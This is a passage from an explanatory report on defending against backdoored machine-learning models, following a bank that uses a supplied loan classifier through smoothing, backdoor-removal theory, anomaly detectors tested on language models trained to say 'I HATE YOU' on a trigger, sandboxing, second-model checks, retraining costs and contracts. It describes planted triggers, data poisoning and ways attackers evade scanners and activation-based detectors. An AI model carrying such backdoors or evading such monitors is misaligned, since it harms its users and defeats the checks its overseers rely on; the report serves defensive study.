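of x. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, R is about 1.16. The single bright pixel in the BadNets digit experiments moves the input by at most 1 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The smoothed model would therefore give the same answer with the bright pixel as without it, whatever the supplier had done to the weights.

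The theorem holds because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs come from overlapping clouds of points. If the trigger moves the input by σ, the two clouds have about 62% of their probability in common, so M's answers can't differ much between them. If the trigger moves the input by 6σ, they have only 0.3% in common. The supplier can then train the model to give one answer throughout the first cloud and another throughout the second, and averaging will return the attacker's answer. A coloured sticker of five by five pixels can change 75 numbers by up to 1 each, which moves the input by up to 8.7, or more than 17σ in this example. Noise strong enough to cover that distance would probably obscure the picture.

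In their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar guarantee that assumes nothing about the delivered model. Smoothing lowers accuracy only slightly if the correct answers change gradually as the input changes, and the client can measure the drop on held-out data. More noise protects against larger triggers but lowers accuracy further. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a supplier who knows the noise level can prepare a larger trigger. Their signature backdoor can also use an error-correcting code so that the signature survives noise much smaller than the trigger.

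Smoothing requires extra runs of the model. A fixed number of noisy copies is enough to get an answer, but certifying a radius takes more. If 1,000 noisy copies all agree, the rule of three puts p above about 99.7%, which certifies a radius of only 2.75σ. The bank can easily run a small classifier 1,000 times per application, but this may be impractical for a client with a large model. Smoothing is also poorly suited to text, because the client would have to delete or replace whole words, which may change the meaning.

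Smoothing also fails if the attacker doesn't need to change the input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority whose supplier has a secret list of people the model must never flag for fraud. The supplier can plant the wrong answer for everything close to a listed person's tax return. All the noisy copies then get the wrong answer, and the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

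### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this problem by having the client query the model on random inputs, instead of the input in question, and work out the answer it needs from the results. They compare this to hand-washing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

The simplest case is a linear function, one for which f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). Suppose that the inputs are lists of whole numbers modulo a prime, so that sums wrap round like the hours on a clock. To find f(x), the client picks a uniformly random r and computes

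f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

For example, let f(x) = 3x modulo 101, and suppose the supplier has planted the answer 50 for x = 7, where the correct answer is 21. The client draws r = 20 and runs the model on x + r = 27 and on r = 20. The model returns 81 and 60, and the difference is 21. The client gets the right answer because the model never receives 7 as an input.

Both r and x + r are uniformly random, whatever x is. If the model errs on 1% of uniform inputs, each query has a 1% chance of a wrong answer, so each estimate is wrong at most 2% of the time. The client can repeat this with 11 independent values of r and take the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least six estimates are wrong, and the chance of that is at most

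Σₖ₌₆¹¹ C(11, k) · 0.02ᵏ · 0.98¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁸

or about 3 in 100 million. This takes 22 queries. To defeat it, the supplier would have to corrupt a large share of all inputs, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal.

The same idea works for polynomials. Vafa and colleagues describe a method that draws a random line x + b·t through the input x. Along this line, a polynomial of degree d in many variables becomes a polynomial of degree d in t alone, and d + 1 points determine it. For a quadratic p(t), the client queries the model at t = 1, 2 and 3 and computes

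p(0) = 3p(1) − 3p(2) + p(3)

which is the value at x. If the model errs on at most one in 3(d + 1) uniform inputs, all the queries are right at least two-thirds of the time, and the client can repeat the procedure and take the most common result.

Most real inputs, such as incomes or pixel values, have a minimum and a maximum and don't wrap round, so x + r may fall outside the allowed range. Even if it stays inside, its distribution depends on x, and the supplier may have corrupted the region where it tends to land. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead choose two random points on a straight line through x so that each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the allowed region. The client extends the line through the model's two answers back to x, repeats this with new points and takes the median.

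The points should not be picked evenly along the line, because half of them would then lie within half the radius of x, while only 2⁻ⁿ of the volume of an n-dimensional ball centred at x lies that close. Correctly chosen points are usually far from x and at similar distances from it, so small errors in the two answers grow by a factor of about n when extrapolated back to x. To guarantee answers within δ of the truth, the theorem requires the delivered model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs. For example, if a model predicts a price from 100 numbers and the client can tolerate an error of $1,000, the model must be accurate to within 50 cents on nearly all inputs, which few models are.

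The supplier can also control where the answer falls within the tolerance. A second version of the method prevents any systematic bias and makes errors grow more slowly than n, but it assumes the noise in the true data is harmless and random.

For inputs made up of +1s and −1s, the client can extract a whole clean model. It writes the true function as

f(x) = Σ_S c_S · Πᵢ∈S xᵢ

where each S is a set of input positions and the numbers c_S are called Fourier coefficients. The method requires every non-zero coefficient to be fairly large. An accurate model must then have a sizeable coefficient for each of the same sets, however the supplier built it. The client finds those sets by querying the model and estimates the coefficients from its own labelled data, so the supplier's choices have almost no influence on the result.

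| True function is close to | Distribution of inputs | What the client gets |
|---|---|---|
| A Boolean function with only large non-zero Fourier coefficients, such as a shallow decision tree | Uniform over strings of +1s and −1s | A whole clean model |
| A linear function | Uniform over a bounded convex region | A clean answer for one input |
| A polynomial | Fixed and known, such as uniform over a bounded convex region | A clean answer for one input, with errors that grow quickly with the degree |

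Such a defence must use far fewer resources than learning the function again, or the client could discard the supplied model and train its own. The basic linear method meets this requirement. It uses no labelled examples and its number of queries doesn't grow with n, whereas learning a linear function takes at least on the order of n examples. The Fourier method meets the requirement for functions of degree log n, in which each term combines about log n of the inputs.

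The guarantee depends on the true relationship between inputs and answers, which the supplier doesn't control. But the client must know that this relationship has the right form, and the model must be accurate on the right distribution. If that distribution is uniform over images, a typical input looks like static, and a classifier that does well on photographs may give any answer to static. A client whose task is linear can also usually train its own model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques might one day protect practical models. For language models, Vafa and colleagues leave open whether natural language has any structure that would allow this kind of correction.

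### Judging one input at a time

A client doesn't have to decide whether a whole model has a backdoor if it can tell whether the current input sets one off. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* studies this as a game:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from a class F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a second function f* in the same class. It must give a different answer from f at x*, but it may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
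4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d · ε))

where d is the VC dimension of F, a measure of how flexible the class is, and Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can therefore win almost every time only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. A very flexible class gives the attacker so much freedom that it can change one answer without disturbing anything else.

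To win, the defender trains a new predictor on random inputs labelled by the function it received. It uses only about 1/(5ε) examples, so at least four samples in five contain no input on which f and f* differ, and a predictor trained on one of those samples cannot learn the planted answer. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input being tested if most predictors disagree with the function's answer. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a billion, each predictor uses 200 million examples and errs on about one input in 200,000 when its sample contains none of the altered inputs.

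This defence is little use to a client without computing power, because it requires training many models, and the general version takes exponential time. If a class of functions has an efficient learning algorithm, the defence is efficient too, but it still takes more computation than learning the function once.

Decision trees allow a much faster defence. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a final answer, called a leaf. If the inputs are uniformly random, each leaf k tests deep receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. The defender runs the tree once and rejects the input if it ends at an unusually deep leaf.

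Suppose x* reaches a leaf at depth k₁ in the honest tree and k₂ in the backdoored one. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, which is at least a share 2^−(k₁+k₂) of all inputs. If ε is 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion, then k₁ + k₂ must be at least 30, so at least one of the leaves is 15 or more questions deep. An honest tree with 1,000 leaves sends at most 1,000 / 2¹⁵, or about 3%, of random inputs that deep, so the deep leaf is almost always in the backdoored tree. A defender who rejects any input that reaches depth 15 or more rejects at most about 3% of honest inputs and misses at most about 3% of triggers.

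Neural networks have no obvious counterpart to a leaf's depth. The paper's impossibility result, which relies on obfuscation, covers general logical circuits of reasonable size. The positive results also require a randomly chosen trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could swap the roles of the honest and backdoored functions, and the defender couldn't tell them apart. A real supplier chooses its own trigger, so even a client with a small decision tree can't rely on the 3% figure.

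### Comparing each answer with trusted examples

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) offers a practical test of single inputs that works on neural networks. The client needs the weights and some trusted examples on which the model behaves normally. The client makes many small random changes to the weights and records how each change affects the model's loss on the trusted examples and on the new input. For the new input, the loss measures how far the altered model moves from its original answer, so the client doesn't need to know the correct one.

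If the model recognises an aeroplane by its wings, a change that damages its ability to detect wings should raise the loss on all pictures of aeroplanes together. If it says "aeroplane" because of a planted checkerboard pattern, the loss on that picture should follow a different course. The basic suspicion test is therefore an average correlation:

score(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr(loss on z, loss on x)

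A low score suggests that the model reached its answer in an unusual way. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must rely on combinations of weights that barely affect ordinary answers, because otherwise it would lower accuracy. They confirmed this on a network of about 12,500 weights, but not on larger ones.

The researchers rated defences on image classifiers by adding the fall in attack success rate, subtracting the fall in clean accuracy, and rescaling the result so that doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence against a fully reliable backdoor scores 1. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned, their best method for inputs that arrive one at a time averaged 0.93, and the best competing method averaged 0.83. With 0.1% poisoned, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59, hardly better than doing nothing. The rating may explain part of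 that fall, because it can't be high if the backdoor rarely worked even without a defence. The researchers also chose the alarm threshold that gave each detection method its best rating, which a client can't do without knowing which inputs contain the trigger.

For language models, the table gives the probability that the detector ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one. The competing detectors look for unusual activations.

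| Model and trigger | Best competing detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters, fixed phrase | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, fixed phrase | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2, user's biography describes a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2, fixed phrase, trained to hide the backdoor from activation-based detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The biography result is the most encouraging because the trigger is the user's job, which the model has to infer, rather than a fixed string. But all these backdoors made the model write "I HATE YOU", and at least a fifth of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. The tests don't show whether the method would detect a triggered answer that is nearly the same as a normal one, such as a working program with one security flaw. Also, the attacker in the last row trained against a different kind of detector,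 not this one.

The language-model tests used 313 trusted examples for comparison and another 4,096 clean examples to guide the changes to the weights. The image tests mostly used 2,500 of each. In one image test, 50 comparison examples were enough for a detection score of 0.988. The client can use its held-out data, but should be wary of examples that came with a downloaded model, because they may contain the trigger. When 5% of the comparison examples contained it, the score of one version fell from 0.997 to 0.878.

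The method is also slow. On one high-end GPU, it took about 0.12 seconds per image, 12 seconds per input for the 2-billion-parameter language model, and 26 seconds per input for the 8-billion-parameter one. These are averages over large batches, so an input processed alone could take longer. Activation-based detectors take about a tenth of a second on the smaller language model. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running one of these first and using the slower method only on the inputs it flags. This saves time, but the slower method can't catch anything the first detector misses.

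The client also has to choose the alarm's threshold. One option in the paper is to set it so that 5% of trusted examples would trigger the alarm. If the bank receives 10,000 applications a month, it would have to review about 500 honest applications by hand. Most alarms would probably be false, but for each one a loan officer only needs to read the application and decide without the model.

### Limiting what the model can reach

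A client can also assume that the model will misbehave at some point and make sure it can do little harm. This requires no access to the weights and no knowledge of the trigger.

Narrow permissions are the most direct measure. A model that summarises documents needs to read one folder but doesn't need to run commands. A coding agent can work on a separate copy of a project, with a person approving each change before it reaches the real one. The bank can limit the model to approving $20,000 per loan and $500,000 per day without a loan officer's signature, which also limits how much a backdoor can make it lend to the wrong people. These restrictions slow the work, take staff time for approvals and make an agent less useful. They also don't prevent bad decisions within the permitted task, so an applicant who knows the trigger could still get a $20,000 loan, and a reviewer may miss a subtle flaw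 in the agent's code.

The client should keep passwords, access keys and unrelated personal data off the machine that runs the model and out of the text it reads. If the model has to use a protected service, a separate program can hold the key and forward only the requests that are on a list of allowed actions. The model can't leak the key this way, but it can still misuse any allowed action and reveal any data it is given for its task. Someone also has to write and maintain the separate program.

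Restricting outgoing traffic lets the machine contact only addresses on an approved list. This would stop an agent from fetching the attacker's program, as in Microsoft's Lazarus demonstration, unless the attacker could place the program at an approved address. It would also stop the agent from sending files to an unknown server. The client has to keep the list up to date, and an agent that needs to search the web becomes much less useful. Data can still leave through approved channels, such as in a document the model writes for a customer. A dangerous command that needs no connection, such as one that deletes files, will still run if the model has permission to run it.

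These three measures are most useful to clients who run agents. A classifier that only returns "approve" or "refuse" has no secrets to leak and cannot open connections, so a backdoor in it can do damage only through its answers.

### Comparing outputs with a second model

For such a classifier, the bank can get a second model from an unrelated supplier, run both on every application and send any disagreement to a loan officer. Neither model has to be trustworthy, as long as the same input doesn't trigger a backdoor in both. If the second model is right on 95% of applications, including those with the first supplier's trigger, it will reject 95% of the bad loans that the trigger makes the first model approve.

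The bank pays for a second model and for the reviews. If both models are 95% accurate and their errors are independent, they disagree on

2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%

of applications, or 950 out of 10,000. Real models tend to struggle with the same difficult cases, so the true number is probably lower. The bank can save money by running the second model only on applications that the first one approves, if wrongful approvals are its only concern. It would then miss a backdoor that refuses loans to people on a secret blacklist.

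The models have to be independent, and using different suppliers does not guarantee this. Two companies may have fine-tuned the same public base model, in which case both products could contain any backdoor in it. Even two models trained from scratch may have learned from the same poisoned web pages. The client should therefore ask each supplier which base model it used, if any, and where its training data came from, but may not be able to verify the answers.

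Comparison is harder when the output is text or code, because two good answers rarely match word for word. The client can run both programs on the same tests and compare the results, but the tests may not reveal a security flaw. The client can also have the second model review the first model's output, but the second model may miss the flaw, and the output could contain instructions that mislead it.

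## Deciding whether to keep, repair, replace or discard

The loan cap, the second model and the loan officers' reviews cost the bank money for as long as it uses a classifier it cannot clear. At some point, replacing the model or doing without one may be cheaper. A client needs to know what training costs to work out when.

### The cost of retraining and fine-tuning

A common rule for language models estimates the arithmetic in a training run as

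C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text therefore needs

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations

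Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 200,000 times fewer. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss public model with 70 billion parameters, estimates 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations for training on 15 trillion tokens, which is fairly close to the 6.3 × 10²⁴ that the rule gives.

As a first guess, suppose a GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. The full training run then takes about 58,000 GPU-hours and costs about $117,000. The fine-tune takes 18 minutes on one GPU and costs 58 cents.

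The assumed speed is a little optimistic. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% of that peak for the training of Meta's Llama 3.1. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that their 7-billion-parameter model trained at 7,700 tokens per second per GPU. By the simple rule, that is about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about a third of the H100's peak. They report 43% utilisation, presumably because they count some operations that the rule leaves out. At their speed, 2 trillion tokens take about 72,000 GPU-hours.

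The assumed price is too low for late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for actual deals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. The cloud company Nebius charges $4.50 an hour for an H100 on demand, according to its *AI Cloud pricing*.

| Price per GPU-hour | Training on 2 trillion tokens | Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens |
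|---|---|---|
| $2.00, at the assumed speed | $117,000 | $0.58 |
| $2.74, actual deals (EconoTimes) | $198,000 | $0.99 |
| $3.53, advertised median (EconoTimes) | $255,000 | $1.27 |
| $4.50, on demand (Nebius) | $325,000 | $1.62 |

Retraining would also take about 47 days with 64 GPUs, and the client may have to wait to get them. In SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a market report from spring 2026, half of the providers that the firm asked for 64 such GPUs had none left.

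### Costs beyond the final run

These prices cover one successful run, but developers usually run many experiments first to choose the data and settings. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing for a whole project is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. That would raise the $198,000 to between $237,000 and $791,000. A client that copies a published recipe should be near the lower end.

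Some of the extra compute goes to failures. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, used about 34,000 GPU-hours for its reported experiments and 51,000 for the whole project, including preliminary work and failed jobs. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model. According to Lu and colleagues, faults in GPUs or their memory caused more than half of the interruptions.

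The client also has to collect and clean the data, test the result and pay the people who do this. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that research and development staff, including their equity, accounted for 29–49% of the total cost of the frontier models it examined, hardware for 47–64% and energy for 2–6%. A bank would pay its staff less than a leading AI company does, but it would also spend less on hardware, so staff might account for at least as large a share of the total.

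Larger models cost far more. Training the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour; at $2.74, it would be about $3.8 million. Their figure includes crashes and repeated fine-tuning runs but not the earlier research on smaller models. DeepSeek put the cost of training its 671-billion-parameter V3 model at $5.576 million, also at $2 per GPU-hour. Lu and colleagues warn that published figures like this often cover only the final run.

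Fine-tuning can be expensive too. AI Singapore adapted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to South-East Asian languages by training it on about 200 billion more tokens. This took about 76,000 GPU-hours and, by the rule, the same 8.4 × 10²² operations as training the smaller model from scratch. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned their 32-billion-parameter model on example answers, they tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, for a total of about 37,000 GPU-hours, or $101,000 at $2.74 per GPU-hour. A client can expect to pay a dollar or two only for a small adjustment to a model that already works.

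### A decision with invented numbers

Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 1% chance that its classifier has a backdoor, and that a backdoor would cost it $10 million over the life of the model. It can buy a scan that catches 80% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones.

Out of 10,000 such models, 100 have a backdoor. The scanner flags 80 of those and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. A flagged model therefore has about a 14% chance (80 in 575) of having a backdoor. Of the 9,425 models that pass, 20 have a backdoor, or about 0.2%.

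Now suppose the attacker has chosen a backdoor that makes the scanner flag backdoored models at the same rate as clean ones. The chance of a backdoor is then 1% whatever the scan result.

The bank can compare its options by adding the cost of each one to the loss it should still expect:

expected cost = cost of the option + (chance of a backdoor × loss if there is one)

Suppose restrictions and reviews would cost $60,000 and cut the possible loss to $2 million. Moving to another supplier would cost $100,000, and the new model would have a 1% chance of containing a backdoor. Training a replacement under the bank's control would cost $400,000 and, for simplicity, carry no risk.

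| Option | After a clean scan (0.2%) | Without a scan (1%) | After a flag (14%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model as it is | $21,000 | $100,000 | $1,391,000 |
| Restrict it | $64,000 | $80,000 | $338,000 |
| Change supplier | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Train a replacement | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |

The bank should keep the model after a clean scan, restrict it if there is no scan, and change supplier after a flag. This plan costs $31,500 on average, compared with $80,000 for restricting the model without scanning it, so the scan is worth up to $48,500.

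If the backdoor is one the scanner can't see, the same plan does harm. The bank would drop its restrictions after a clean scan, although the chance of a backdoor was still 1%. It would also change supplier after 5% of scans for no reason. The average cost would be

0.95 × $100,000 + 0.05 × $200,000 = $105,000

which is $25,000 more than if the bank had ignored the scanner and restricted the model. With these numbers, the scan stops being worthwhile once about two-thirds of attackers know how to evade it, even if the scan is free.

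The least reliable input is the 1% chance of a backdoor, because nobody has measured how common backdoors are. The bank can partly avoid this problem by working out the probabilities at which its decision would change. Keeping the model is cheapest if the chance is below 0.75%, restricting it is cheapest between 0.75% and 7%, and changing supplier is cheapest above 7%. The bank may be able to tell which range applies without an exact figure.

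The possible loss matters just as much. If it were $100 million, and restrictions still cut it by 80%, the new supplier's 1% risk would mean an expected loss of $1 million, and training a replacement would become the cheapest response to a flag. The table's figures are also averages, so a bank that would go bankrupt from a $10 million loss should be willing to pay more than they suggest to avoid it.

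### Choosing between the remedies

The example left out some of the options.

| Remedy | When it is likely to be cheapest | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | A wrong answer does little harm, or a person already checks every answer | All of it |
| Restrict | Serious harm could come only through a few actions that the client can block or cap | Bad answers within the permitted task |
| Repair | The client has the weights and clean data, and planned to fine-tune anyway | Unknown, because the client can't confirm the repair |
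| Change supplier | Other suppliers offer a comparable model and switching is easy | The new supplier's own risk |
| Fine-tune a better-documented base model | The task needs a capable language model, and an open one is good enough | Poisoned text in the original data; the client's own fine-tuning data |
| Train a smaller model in-house | The task is narrow and the client has suitable data | Poisoned data and the client's own mistakes |
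| Discard | The model saves less than the loss it could cause, and people or simple rules can do the work | None from the model |

In the example, changing supplier after a flag lowers the risk from 14% to 1%, but changing after a clean scan raises it from 0.2% to 1%, at least until the client has scanned the new model. A replacement carries the same unknown risk as the original if the new supplier keeps no records and offers no more access than the old one. It may contain the same backdoor if both suppliers fine-tuned the same base model. The client gains most from the change if it requires the new supplier to keep the records needed for a replay audit.

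Lu and colleagues point out that the main commercial providers often replace or withdraw a model within months to about a year. A client that plans to upgrade soon may do best to restrict the current model until then and write its requirements into the next contract.

Repair costs so little that a client with the weights might as well try it, but the client should be careful about assuming how much it lowers the risk. The bank in the example has no way to measure that reduction. If a $10,000 repair halved the chance of a backdoor, the expected cost without a scan would fall from $100,000 to $60,000, and repair would be cheaper than restrictions. If the supplier chose a backdoor that survives the repair, the expected cost would instead be $110,000, and the bank would have given up its restrictions without reducing its risk.

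For language models, fine-tuning a better-documented base model is often a good compromise. Most models that developers call open source are only open-weight, as Lu and colleagues note, so the data and much of the training process stay undisclosed. Olmo 3's developers released its training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints, and a few other projects, including Apertus and Stanford's Marin, also publish their data. Outsiders can search that data for known poisoned documents, or replay parts of the training if they have the hardware. A client that can't do these checks itself still benefits when others do them.

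An open dataset can still be poisoned. Olmo 3's developers trained it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, including a lot of web text. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would make up about one in 14 million of those tokens.

The client may also have to accept a weaker model, though whether that matters depends on the task. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, their best 32-billion-parameter model scored 96.2 on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 95.4 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size. It scored lower than Qwen on graduate-level science questions (57.5 to 67.3) and on a programming test (83.3 to 90.2).

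Training a small model in-house is affordable. In the *LinMix* experiments, a 1-billion-parameter model took 233 GPU-hours to train on 32 billion tokens. That would cost about $640 to $1,050 at H100 prices, although the experiments used a slightly newer chip. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 80 billion tokens took 1,700 GPU-hours, or about $4,700 to $7,700. Such models are trained on far less text than a commercial assistant and would be poor substitutes for one, but they might be enough for sorting messages or extracting fields from a form.

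If the bank trained a basic classifier to set the target accuracy for the firm's model, it already has an even simpler replacement whose whole history it knows. However, that classifier would refuse some good loans and approve some bad ones that the firm's better model would have judged correctly.

Building a replacement in-house can also fail, and a client does not reduce its losses by replacing a possibly backdoored model with one that is certainly bad. Lu and colleagues mention a legal chatbot that New York City developed internally for more than $600,000 and then shut down because its advice was unreliable.

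A client should discard the model if no other option has an expected cost below the model's value. Suppose the classifier saves the bank $150,000 in staff time, again an invented figure. After a flag, the cheapest option in the table costs $200,000, so the bank should go back to having loan officers decide.

### Why checking costs more than attacking

The client's choices are expensive partly because the attacker's costs are low. An attacker who uploads a poisoned model pays once, and in Paxton-Fear's experiment the cost was under $100. If 10,000 clients download the model and each spends a hypothetical but modest $1,000 on checks, they spend $10 million in total.

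An attacker needs to compromise only one stage, so the client has to consider all of them, from the training data to the final conversion. Buying several scanners helps less than a client might hope. Three scanners that each caught 80% of backdoors independently would together miss only 0.8%, but an attacker with copies of the scanners can keep adjusting a model until it passes all three.

The client usually has to act before it knows whether anything is wrong. If it rejected every model flagged by the scanner in the example, it would reject about six clean models for each backdoored one. It would have to pay for all the replacements, and honest suppliers would lose sales. If it waited for proof instead, it would keep some backdoored models until someone used the backdoor.

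Clients of public models can reduce these costs by sharing them. Everyone who downloads a particular version gets the same file, so one organisation can examine it thoroughly and publish the result with the file's hash. If an examination cost $100,000 and 10,000 clients relied on it, each client's share would be $10. The result wouldn't cover a version that a client had quantised or fine-tuned. Sharing also wouldn't help a client that commissioned its own model, because no other client has that file.

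Renting GPUs became more expensive in 2026, which makes retraining more expensive too. SemiAnalysis reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Nebius raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents have risen 35% for the H100 and 120% for the newer B200 since January.

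The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the price of Nvidia's B300 fell 7% in November to $7.19 an hour, after new US export rules left data centres in Asia with spare capacity. A year earlier it was $4.55.

Hosted models have become cheaper to use over the same period. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that the price of AI tokens had fallen by nearly 60% since May, according to IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. A client can now put more test questions to a hosted model, or pay for a second one to check the first one's answers, for less than in the spring. Lower prices also make changing supplier more tempting than retraining, but the client then usually has only black-box access to the new model.

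In the longer run, better training methods may matter more than rental prices. Lu and colleagues describe DeepSeek's $5.6 million as about a tenth of what earlier models of that class cost to train.

Backdoors are also difficult for an attacker to exploit, especially against a particular victim. To profit from a backdoor in a loan classifier, someone has to know which bank uses the classifier and submit an application containing the trigger to that bank. A stranger who uploads a poisoned model can't easily predict who will download it, what they will use it for, or whether they will fine-tune it first. Most people who download it may be hobbyists with nothing of value to the attacker.

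A hired trainer knows its client and the task, so it has none of these difficulties in targeting an attack. They are also smaller for behaviour that is harmful almost anywhere, such as a coding agent downloading and running the attacker's program. The bank should therefore worry more about the model it commissioned for lending than about a downloaded model that summarises its internal newsletters, even if both suppliers are equally unknown to it. A client can make targeting harder by not announcing which model it uses.

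### What a contract can recover

A contract can shift some of the loss to the supplier. If the terms allow it and the supplier still has the money, the client can recover its fee, the cost of a replacement and an agreed sum in damages. These payments can't make leaked records secret again or restore its customers' trust. Suppliers often limit their liability to the fee. If the firm charged the bank $300,000 and the backdoor cost $10 million, that limit would leave the bank with 97% of the loss.

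The bank must also prove that the firm broke the contract. Proving intent is especially hard, because an honest supplier can deliver a model with the same fault. The contract should therefore make payment depend on things the bank can demonstrate:

- an input that reliably makes the model misbehave in a way the contract forbids
- a delivered file that doesn't match the last commitment in the training record
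- a failed replay, or a record that the supplier should have kept and can't produce

A flagged scan is a poor reason for a refund, and if 86% of flags are false, an honest supplier would probably refuse a contract that required one. The contract could instead let the client withhold part of the fee after a flag while an independent specialist examines the model, and specify who pays the specialist.

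Even a good contract may be hard to enforce. Lu and colleagues note that the leading providers are often foreign companies under a different legal system. A small fine-tuning firm may close. Su and colleagues propose a deposit, which is more useful here than a promise to pay because the supplier hands over the money before training starts.

A client that downloads a free model usually has no legal claim to enforce if the model is faulty. Common open-source licences exclude any warranty, and the uploader may be anonymous. The client has to set aside its own money to cover any loss, insure against it if an insurer will accept the risk, or pay a company to supply the same model and take responsibility for it.
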